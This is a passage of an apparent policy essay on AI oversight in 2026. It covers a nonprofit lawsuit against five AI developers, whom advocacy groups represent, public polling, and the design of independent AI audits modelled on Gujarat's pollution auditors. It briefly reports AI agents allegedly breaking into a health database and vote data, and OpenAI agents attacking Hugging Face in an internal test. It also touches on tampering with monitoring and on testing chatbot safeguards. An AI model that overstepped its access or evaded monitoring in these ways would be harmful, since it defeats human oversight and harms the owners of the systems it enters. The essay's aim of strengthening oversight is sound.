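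Amodei also compared AI's progress to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and can now go 200. He said Anthropic might drive at only 90 and use the rest of its new speed to build the model properly. That would be restraint, but Anthropic would still be going 50% faster than before, and his critics want it to stop speeding up.

Anthropic had given a fuller defence in September, after its researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". It told reporters it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, and pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology. The index grades support the comparison with other companies, but being better than Meta does not address the signatories' complaint that Anthropic falls short of its own warnings.

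Nobody outside Anthropic can enforce Amodei's new promise. The trust that elects most of the company's directors might try, but NPR notes that the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders backs them.

### The lawsuit

On 12 November, six days before the MisAnthropic Statement, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX Super Intelligence, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, in San Francisco Superior Court. The nonprofits were Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and Heat Initiative, which is best known for campaigning on children's safety online. The founders of Heat Initiative and Irreplaceable also signed the statement.

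According to Nagle, in *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*, the suit makes a single claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, that the companies are creating a public nuisance. The law forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A practice that breaks another law counts as unlawful under this one, so plaintiffs can base their claims on violations of other laws. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as health or safety. Californian cities and counties won a nuisance case against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous.

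The plaintiffs don't have to show that a catastrophe has happened, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a court stop anyone who "proposes to engage" in a forbidden practice. Private plaintiffs cannot collect damages under the law, so the case is mainly about the companies' future conduct. The nonprofits still cite past incidents as evidence of danger, including ones in which AI agents allegedly got into a government health database and a state's vote-count data.

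The paint companies' knowledge was central to the lead paint case, and the nonprofits rely heavily on the AI developers' own words. The complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, alleges that "there is no reliable method to control their AI systems" and that the developers know this. It cites Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world and Amodei's 2025 suggestion of a 25% chance of a disastrous outcome.

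These quotations are weaker evidence than they look. Altman was half joking, and added that there would be great companies in the meantime. Amodei's 25% covers AI development as a whole over many years. A Californian judge deciding whether to stop something before trial considers how likely the plaintiffs are to win and how much harm each side would suffer in the meantime. The chance that one of these five companies causes a disaster in the months before trial is much lower than 25%, though even a small chance could matter a lot if the harm were large enough. Anthropic also told investors that its safeguards might prove inadequate, but companies routinely list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

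### What the court would have to order

The nonprofits want an immediate injunction against building or deploying any system more capable than each company's current best. They also want the court to stop AI systems from directing AI research on their own.

An order like this would solve part of the problem that Anthropic blamed for its broken promise, because a court could stop five of the main competitors on the same day. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and American companies outside the lawsuit could carry on. The effect on safety would depend on how far behind those companies are and how long the order lasted.

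The developers had not set out their defences when CBS News asked for comment. Californian law suggests several:

- **The plaintiffs have lost nothing.** Since 2004, a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association count staff time that it had spent responding to an insurer's policy. The four nonprofits can try the same argument, but they would have to show that the developers' conduct made them divert resources, and time spent on the lawsuit itself doesn't count.
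- **The harm is everybody's.** A private plaintiff can normally sue over a public nuisance only after suffering some special harm that the general public did not. The companies could argue that the nonprofits are using the Unfair Competition Law to get around this rule.
- **This is a job for legislators.** Californian courts can decline an unfair-competition case that would require them to set complicated economic policy. The state has already considered a law against releasing unreasonably risky models, and its governor vetoed it. The nonprofits could reply that a veto doesn't make a nuisance legal.
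- **The order would be too vague.** A new model might be better at mathematics and worse at planning. A judge would need a way to decide whether it was "more capable", and even specialists disagree about how to measure that.

The companies could also argue that the order would restrict free speech, or that one state's court should not control research across the country. The objection about legislators seems the most likely to defeat the plaintiffs, because a judge can accept it without denying that AI is dangerous.

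The need to post a bond could stop an early injunction even if the judge were sympathetic. California normally requires private plaintiffs who win an injunction before trial to post one, to cover the other side's losses if the order was wrong. If a month's delay cost each company $2 billion, as in the invented example of the extra safety test, the bond for five companies could reach $10 billion a month. The true loss would be smaller because companies that stop together don't lose their lead to one another, but even 1% of that sum is $100 million.

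California attorney general Rob Bonta's separate suit against OpenAI avoids several of these problems. He does not have to post a bond or show that he lost money or suffered special harm, and he can ask for civil penalties. He is also asking for much less, since he wants OpenAI to change its practices, not stop building better models. His case is therefore more likely to produce an order, but the nonprofits' case would change much more if it succeeded.

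The filing was the latest known step in the nonprofits' case as of early December. Defendants in California usually have 30 days to respond after being served, so their answers were not yet due.

### Whether confrontation costs cooperation

Most lawyers would probably not expect an injunction, but a lawsuit can uncover information without one. Musk lost his case against OpenAI, yet his trial put on record that the nonprofit's safety committee had twice asked for a model to be delayed. If the new case survives the companies' first attempts to end it, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. They would get information that METR sees only by agreement, and developers would have to persuade a judge before redacting any of it. The companies would get the same powers over the plaintiffs. OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics in 2025 suggest that it would use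 those powers, and the documents it obtained could include the plaintiffs' messages with nonprofits that never joined the suit.

Groups that need access to AI companies have the most to lose from public attacks on them. If companies come to see the whole field as hostile, they could stop giving access to anyone in it, including researchers who had no part in the attacks. None of the 92 initial signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement listed METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research, Epoch AI or GovAI as an affiliation. Some of these groups' staff surely disagreed with the statement, but working with Anthropic also gave them a reason not to sign.

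So far, companies seem able to tell the groups apart. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators on 16 November, four days after the lawsuit named it as a defendant. The parties had presumably negotiated the terms earlier, so this is only modest evidence. There was also no sign by early December that Anthropic had reduced METR's access.

Many groups have no cooperation with AI companies to lose by suing them. When Anthropic decided in April that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release widely, it brought in 12 technology and finance companies and about 40 other organisations to prepare for the cybersecurity threat. Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, complain that it included no unions or AI accountability groups.

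Confrontation may even help the groups that cooperate. Coxon attacked the industry from inside when he publicly resigned in September, and the Los Angeles Times describes Amodei's essay on slowing down, which proposed embedded evaluators, as a response to him. A month later METR had the best access any developer had given it. Coxon's resignation can't fully explain this, because the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* was already reporting in June on an Anthropic proposal for a collective slowdown. But a company under public attack has more reason to want a respected outsider to vouch for it, and METR can ask for better terms in return.

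Research on other movements gives this idea some support. After climate activists blocked a London motorway in 2022, a survey found that support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth had risen slightly. People may have come to see it as the reasonable alternative. The effect depends on the public telling moderate and radical groups apart, which is harder when both call their work AI safety.

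*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an "acrimonious split" between Anthropic and the movement that helped to create it. The Center for AI Safety built its case against Anthropic largely from material the company had published, including its safety policy and its warnings about self-improving AI. Other executives could reasonably conclude that it is safer to say less, because a developer that makes no promises and issues no warnings can't be accused of failing to act on them. Targeting OpenAI or Meta would not have had this drawback.

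The opposite mistake is to let a company keep the benefits of a promise it has dropped. Anthropic's reputation for caution helped it to recruit staff and win over legislators. If critics had said nothing when it gave up the pause, other developers would have learned that a safety promise attracts good people at the start and can be abandoned without consequence. Campaigners can reduce the damage by also criticising developers that never made a promise. The lawsuit, which names five companies, does this better than the statement.

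## Whom civil-society groups speak for, and where they disagree

A group can take no money from industry and still not represent the public. The nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November 2026 are independent of those companies, but the public did not elect them to decide how fast AI should develop. The same is true of nearly every group in this field.

### To whom each kind of group answers

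Unions have the strongest claim to speak for people other than their own staff and donors, because their members fund them and choose their leaders. American law requires private-sector unions to elect local officers by secret ballot at least every three years. But a union answers only to its members, who may benefit from a rule that harms everyone else. Elections also don't guarantee independence from industry. In 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced a $23 million academy to train teachers in AI, with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

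Some consumer groups let members vote for the board, while in others a "member" is anyone who donates or joins a mailing list, and an unhappy member can only leave. Expert institutes such as GovAI and AI Now have no members. They expect to be heard because of their expertise, and other researchers can damage their reputation by exposing their mistakes.

Donor-funded campaigns have to please their donors. A campaign that relies on small gifts from thousands of people loses income when it loses public support. The Future of Life Institute faces little of this pressure, because one gift of cryptocurrency lets it campaign for years without raising more money. The gift protects it from financial pressure by companies, but also by the public and other donors.

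| Type of group | Who can replace its leaders | What it loses if it performs badly | Whom it may neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | Its members | Elections and dues | Everyone outside the union |
| Consumer group | Its members or its board | Subscriptions and donations | People who don't join |
| Expert institute | Its board | Grants and the respect of other experts | People whom experts rarely meet |
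| Donor-funded campaign | Its board, perhaps under pressure from donors | Donations | People its donors don't think about |

More elections wouldn't fully solve the problem, because people in other countries and future generations have a stake in AI but can't join an American union. Institutes and campaigns often claim to speak for them, and somebody should, but these people can't object if a group gets their interests wrong.

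### The dispute over priorities

In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, mainly about the dangers of the most advanced models. Twelve civil-society participants issued a joint communique, which the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights group, published in full in *CDT, Civil Society Reps to UK AI Safety Summit Urge Focus* (2023). The Center described the signatories as 12 organisations, but five were individuals. None of the twelve was a union or a consumer group. The signatories admitted that only a small part of civil society had been invited and that they could not speak for all the communities AI affects.

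They wanted governments to act first on harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination, breaches of privacy and unfair decisions about pay or welfare benefits. They considered voluntary promises insufficient and asked governments to enforce existing laws, then pass new ones that would require independent testing, make companies liable for harm and let regulators punish them. They wrote that companies should not "mark their own homework" and that regulators and researchers should set the terms on which evaluators get access. They also wanted researchers to study AI where people use it, not only in laboratories, and to ask whether a task needs AI at all.

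People who put catastrophic risk first reply that when an algorithm wrongly denies someone benefits, that person can appeal or sue, and legislators can fix the rule afterwards. Nobody could fix the rules after a catastrophe that killed most people, so those rules have to work the first time. Few people work on preventing such a catastrophe, which is another reason for some groups to specialise in it.

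In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published a few weeks before the summit, RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday said experts "can, and should" discuss both. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, answered that advocates may get only "one shot" before Congress stops paying attention to technology.

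The public seems able to worry about both existential risk and immediate harms. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur, summarises the result. The finding doesn't address Venkatasubramanian's concern, which was about legislators' time.

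The communique also argued that laws and regulators that deal with today's problems lay the groundwork for dealing with later ones, which could unite the two sides. Its demand about access is one example. If regulators had set the terms in 2026, METR would not have had to worry that companies might quietly drop out of its pilot. Independent testing, incident reporting and liability can also help with both current and later problems.

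The entrepreneur's essay offers a British precedent. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died, a coroner found that harmful online content had contributed to her death. Her father's campaign helped produce the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than the content she saw. But the entrepreneur concedes that the overlap between rules for immediate harms and rules for frontier AI is the essay's least proven claim. The Online Safety Act regulates services that people use, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. A limit on computing power would not help someone rejected for a job by a biased program. Rights groups failed to get discrimination onto the EU code's compulsory list of risks, so they have reason to doubt that rules against catastrophe will protect the people they work for.

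### The charge of outsized influence

Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. The three senators leading on AI under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the story for Fortune, described the influence as covert.

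Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress away from present harms and towards rules that suited the biggest developers. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who later signed the Bletchley communique, warned that only a few companies could comply with a licensing system for advanced AI. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, had financial and personal links to Open Philanthropy.

Horizon replied that it had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, argued that rules for frontier models would burden rich developers and spare small ones. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners".

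Some evidence undermines these replies. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy granted RAND $5.5 million to study the risks of advanced AI. That same month, RAND's Jeff Alstott emailed a licensing proposal to members of another philanthropic network. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the proposal was not final.

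Other evidence supports Horizon. *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled* is a forum post from inside the AI safety movement complaining that some Horizon fellows actively work against the movement's aims. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Even if each worked in a different office, they would be in under 3% of congressional offices, though a fellow who works for a senator writing an AI bill matters far more than the average fellow.

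The network has had modest results in law. Congress never passed the licensing system that Raji feared. The clearest sign of influence came in October 2023, when RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, said at an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a coming White House action. That month, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers to report their largest training runs. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

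Open Philanthropy's influence was large for a charity but looks small beside industry's. It gave $97 million to one Georgetown University think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and few rights groups have a comparable donor. But Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia helped pay, through a scientific society, for a separate group of AI fellows in Congress. In Britain, by the entrepreneur's figures, AI companies and their allies had more than 530 meetings at ministerial level and outnumbered all other voices by almost nine to one.

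Critics repeated the charge more harshly in September 2026, after the heads of several developers called for a slowdown. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a 2024 survey in which effective altruists were 69% male, 75% white and 70% left-leaning, with an average age of 32. The movement isn't representative of the American population, but that has no bearing on whether its warnings are true.

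Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that effective altruism has long given much more money to global health than to AI. He is right, but that doesn't make AI safety groups less dependent on the movement.

The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* goes further and alleges a premeditated campaign. The student paper relies heavily on shared donors, past jobs and political gifts. These show that many of the people involved know one another, which was already known, but they don't show that those people planned the events of the summer. OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack that began those events. The paper also describes Jaan Tallinn as the current leader of the Future of Life Institute, but its president is Anthony Aguirre.

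### Why the movement looks like a bid for power

Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, offered a less conspiratorial explanation for this suspicion in a 2024 post, *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*. He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning it tends to do things that significantly increase its power. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students, prefers to hire people who share its worries, and tries to keep some research secret.

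Ngo thought every effective group must seek some power, and he did not accuse anyone of selfishness. He argued that AI safety groups seek power more than most advocates do because they feel great urgency, care mainly about results and focus on elites. Outsiders see only the actions, which look the same whether a group wants to protect the world or control it, so people push back against its growing power without first deciding whether its arguments are good.

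As a remedy, he proposed informing the public, working against concentrations of power, and caring more about whether decision-makers are competent than whether they already fear AI. He also advised people to stop thinking it was their job to ensure a good outcome, because someone who thinks that way will try to control everyone who might interfere, provoke resistance, and then want still more control.

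One reader later objected that Ngo had underestimated American polarisation, and that AI safety would divide the parties as soon as it became a major issue, however modestly its supporters behaved. The attacks of 2026 fit both accounts. Trump's officials had their own reasons to resist a slowdown, including competition with China, so they might have attacked the movement even if it had behaved more modestly. But the movement was easy to attack because it relied so heavily on a few donors and a private network.

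### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute tried to broaden the movement at a meeting in New Orleans on 26–28 January 2026. About 90 political, religious and community leaders attended, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, a summary of a report in The Verge. They did not know who else was coming until they arrived. The institute deliberately excluded industry, although it had invited technology executives to its 2017 AI conference at Asilomar.

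Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), released on 4 March, has 33 principles that combine the agendas that had clashed at Bletchley. Some concern catastrophe, such as those calling for an off-switch for powerful systems and the conditional ban on superintelligence that the institute had already called for in 2025. Others concern privacy, monopolies, chatbots that exploit children, and companies' liability for harm, and one would deny AI systems legal personhood.

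The institute's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), names the main supporters. The unions include the American Federation of Teachers and SAG-AFTRA, which represents actors. The Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America signed. Individual endorsers include Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

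This alliance is much broader than the one at Bletchley, and unlike AI safety groups, the unions have leaders who must answer to members. But the signatories agreed only with the "spirit" of the principles and did not rank them, which a bill would force them to do. Project Liberty Institute signed while noting that the parts on liability and competition needed more work.

The full list of organisations accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) is less impressive than its length suggests. It includes a travel website and a sports photography business, repeats several names, and has none of the seven organisations that signed the Bletchley communique. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, endorsed the declaration as an individual, but the coalition grew mainly by adding unions, churches and conservatives rather than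 by winning over the rights institutes.

### What the public fears

Several American surveys from 2026 allow a comparison of the public's worries with the groups' campaigns. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June, and TechSpot (2026) reports that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes Chapman University's ranking of fears of all kinds. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and an Associated Press-NORC poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), followed the attack on Hugging Face.

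| Worry about AI | Finding | Reported by | Groups that campaign on it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human survival | 73% are concerned about a threat to it | Quinnipiac University Poll | Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, PauseAI, MIRI |
| Jobs | 71% expect fewer jobs over the next 20 years | TechSpot | Unions |
| Politics | Third among all fears | Marketplace | Public Citizen and other democracy groups |
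| The environment | Just behind high medical bills, which came 18th | Marketplace | Local opponents of data centres |
| Personal relationships | In the top 25 fears | Marketplace | Child-safety and religious groups |

Campaigners against superintelligence are voicing a worry that much of the public shares. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted the government to protect workers. But respondents to the Quinnipiac poll were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others than about AI itself, and respondents to the Chapman survey feared corrupt officials most.

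Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters, the Future of Life Institute offered a choice between two visions. One combined human control, protection of children, privacy and accountable companies, and the other combined fast progress with light rules. Respondents preferred the first by 80% to 10%, but anyone who cared strongly about even one of its items had a reason to choose it. In the same poll, 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe, but the question mentioned no drawbacks. Nearly half of adults in the AP-NORC poll thought competing with China was highly important, and some people with that view might have hesitated to support a prohibition if the question had mentioned China.

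Worry about AI doesn't always lead to action. According to the entrepreneur's essay, in March 2026 the Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on its index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. PauseAI's largest protest, in London that February, drew about 300 people, while a petition in one small Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre.

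The essay therefore advises safety groups to organise people around harms close to home and teach them about the larger dangers later. This would probably attract more support, but it could also misrepresent what supporters believe. Parents who sign a petition about chatbots have not endorsed a worldwide halt to AI research, and a group that counted them as supporting a halt would confirm the suspicions Ngo described. The groups could avoid this by asking people about each demand separately.

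### Outside the United States and Britain

The best-funded groups are overwhelmingly American. METR, Redwood Research, Epoch AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, all based in the United States, have each raised or spent more than $20 million in recent years. The Future of Life Institute is also American. Britain has GovAI, ControlAI and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Groups elsewhere, such as SaferAI in France and the KIRA Center in Germany, are mostly much smaller. The declaration's list includes organisations from India, Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates, but none is known to have a budget comparable to those of the large American groups.

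Groups have practical reasons to be based near the leading developers, most of which are American. They can meet the developers' staff, lobby their legislators and sue them in local courts. But people everywhere would suffer from a catastrophe, and many countries already use AI systems that their citizens had no part in designing. The Bletchley signatories asked governments to include more people from outside the Global North, although nearly all of them worked at American or British institutions.

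New money from Anthropic's shareholders could pay for groups in other countries, but it would not automatically make them representative. A group in Nairobi that depends on a donor in San Francisco still has to satisfy that donor. Some governments also restrict foreign donations. India, for example, requires charities to get official permission before accepting them, which gives the government power over its critics. The international agreements that MIRI and others want would need support from countries like Kenya and India, where few people have so far had a chance to say what the agreements should contain.

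## Rules that would keep outside oversight independent

Other industries have long had overseers who depend on the companies they review, and economists have tested a remedy in a large field experiment.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to hire an outside auditor each year. The auditor visits three times, measures the plant's water and air pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. From the start, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

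Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 240 plants kept the old system. For the other 233, chosen at random, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, usually less than it cost to take the measurements properly.
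- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per plant, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit, and 29% of their readings falsely showed that a plant complied. They reported 7% of plants as over the limit for particulates when the true figure was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to under 6% of readings.

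Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors. Under the old system, a reputation for leniency won business, and an auditor who skipped the measurements could charge less. Under the new system, plants could neither choose nor dismiss their auditors, so leniency no longer won business.

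Random assignment would probably have achieved little alone, because a plant could still have bribed its auditor. The repeat visits made bribery riskier. If each false report had a one-in-five chance of a check, an auditor who filed ten would have about an 89% chance of facing at least one. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one helped. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped.

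Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, but this result is less secure than the one on honesty. The drop came from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants probably cleaned up because an honest report was likely to bring them a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%.

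### What does not carry over to AI

Anthropic's contract with Accenture resembles Gujarat's old system because Anthropic chose the evaluator and pays it. METR takes no fee, but Anthropic also chose it and can stop inviting it, so the lesson from Gujarat that applies to METR is about who chooses the evaluator.

Other parts of the experiment are harder to copy. Water pollution has a legal limit, and another laboratory can repeat a reading within days. AI has no agreed limit for the risk of losing control, and two careful evaluators can disagree about that risk. Paying evaluators a bonus for matching each other would reward them for thinking alike. A second team could still repeat a sample of the tests, which would catch invented or carelessly measured results.

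Gujarat also had more than 30 audit firms with similar skills. AI has few evaluators, and their skills differ, so a random draw could send biosecurity specialists to investigate deceptive behaviour. Evaluators also need months to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors need this kind of learning time, so an AI evaluator could serve a fixed term of several years.

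The experiment also had a cooperative regulator. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the pollution board approved the changes and joined the study team. A plant that refused an audit could lose its water and electricity, whereas no AI developer faces a similar penalty for refusing an evaluation by METR.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for AI audits. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, now works at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. Several co-authors are at METR, Apollo Research and other groups that could get more work if governments adopted the plan.

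Like METR in its Frontier Risk Report, they want auditors to examine whole companies instead of single models, so that the auditors don't miss a dangerous model used only internally.

Their plan has four levels, each with more access than the one before:

| Level | Length | Access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, its written reasoning, and limited internal information | Deliberate concealment and undisclosed models | $300,000–600,000 |
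| 2. Moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of computing power, and staff interviews | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware, and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

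Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January they thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. Level 4 is for cases where the auditor must assume that a company or country is trying to cheat, such as an agreement between the United States and China. MIRI's proposed treaty would need something like level 4.

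METR's October terms with Anthropic go beyond level 2 in some respects, since METR's staff have nearly the same access as an Anthropic employee. The terms fall short of level 3 because METR can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models and has no authority to examine whatever it likes.

The costs are rough guesses, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. The levels are still useful, because a company that had passed a three-week test could no longer present it as a thorough audit.

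### Banks, company accounts and air crashes

Older forms of oversight divide the powers to appoint, pay, compel and publish in different ways:

| Overseer | Who appoints it? | Who pays? | Who can compel evidence? | Who publishes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners of US national banks | A government agency | The banks, through fees to the agency | The agency | Nobody, in most cases, because examination reports are confidential |
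| Auditors of US listed companies | A committee of the company's board | The company | Nobody directly, but the auditor can refuse to approve the accounts | The company, which must include the auditor's opinion |
| US air-accident investigators | The government | Taxpayers | The investigators, by subpoena | The investigators |
| Most AI evaluators in late 2026 | The developer | Donors, governments or the developer | Nobody | The evaluator or developer, usually after redactions |

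Banks pay for their own examination, but this does less damage than it might because a bank can't pick its examiner. The system worked worse where lenders could change their regulator by changing their legal form. The mortgage company Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007, shortly before the financial crisis. That office depended on fees from the lenders it supervised, so it had a reason to attract them. Congress later abolished it.

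Financial auditing is closer to Gujarat's old system, because companies still hire their own auditors. After the fraud at the energy company Enron, Congress created a nonprofit, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to inspect auditors of listed companies. A levy on those companies provides most of its money. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the securities regulator urged Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress declined.

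The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, is the best model for an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. Airlines and manufacturers help it gather facts but do not write its conclusions. The board cannot punish them, and the law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to hide their mistakes. Unlike METR and Redwood, a public investigator could have required OpenAI to explain why its safeguards failed.

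### Access that a company cannot withdraw

A legal right of access would remove an evaluator's main reason to hold back a damaging finding. A fixed multi-year contract would also help, although the pressure would return as renewal approached.

The main drawback of giving auditors access is the risk to company secrets. Each additional person with access can leak information or become a target for hackers, and METR has already suffered a theft. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors read the most sensitive material on company premises, using company devices, and dividing it among several people. An independent mediator would settle disputes about access quickly. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor could assume the worst and say so in its report.

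A legal right to inspect a company can't make its employees helpful. Staff who would talk freely to someone the company had invited may answer an inspector only through lawyers. The law therefore works best when it sets a minimum level of access and leaves companies free to offer more.

### Who should pay

Under pooled funding, an independent body collects money from several payers, so no evaluator depends directly on the company it reviews. This would not need to be expensive. If 12 developers each had an audit costing $5 million a year, the total would be $60 million, less than 0.01% of the capital spending that the four largest technology companies planned for 2026. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to spend over three times that total per year on their own arrangement.

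The body that holds the shared pool of money for evaluations must also choose the evaluators. If developers chose them, evaluators could still attract work by being lenient. The largest contributor to a voluntary pool could also threaten to leave after a bad report. A compulsory levy would prevent that, but it would give whoever sets the levy power over the evaluators. A government that disliked them, for example, could cut their budget.

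Brundage and colleagues also consider having insurers pay for audits, since insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk. This could work well for ordinary accidents, but less well for a catastrophe too large to insure. They don't recommend a particular model because there is little evidence on the alternatives, but they want to see progress by the end of 2026 in moving away from payment by the audited company.

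### The final say on publication

An evaluator with editorial independence may still disagree with a company about redactions. Brundage and colleagues propose sending such disputes to an arbitrator and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. That way, someone who could act on a dangerous finding would see it even if the public couldn't.

However, they would let the company publish the summary, as long as the auditor confirmed it was fair. This is weaker than letting the auditor write it, because an accurate summary can still put the most worrying finding in its last paragraph.

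The best objection to full publication is about safety rather than trade secrets. A report that explains how to disable a company's monitoring could help an attacker or an AI system that reads it. It is reasonable to delay publication while the company fixes the problem, but the delay needs an end date. Otherwise, the company could keep postponing publication by never finishing the repair.

### Conflicts of interest

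In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. A harsh audit would have put both fees at risk. In their open letter of September 2026, the researchers opposed other significant business between evaluators and developers to prevent this kind of conflict.

Brundage and colleagues propose further rules. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and everyone involved should disclose their financial ties. People who move between developers and auditors should wait out a cooling-off period first. Auditors should avoid depending on one client for too much of their revenue.

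Such rules are hard to apply in a small field. Other professions often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as too much to take from one client. An evaluator with five equal clients gets 20% of its fees from each, so it would break either limit even if it worked for most of the leading developers. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit. They also suggest letting recent company employees do narrow technical jobs on an audit but not lead it, so that the audit team can use their knowledge while limiting their influence.

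### Protection for outside testers and employees

Researchers do some useful testing without any agreement with the company. A researcher might try to make a public chatbot explain how to build a weapon, to see whether its safeguards work. Companies' terms of use often forbid this, so the researcher could lose their account or face a lawsuit.

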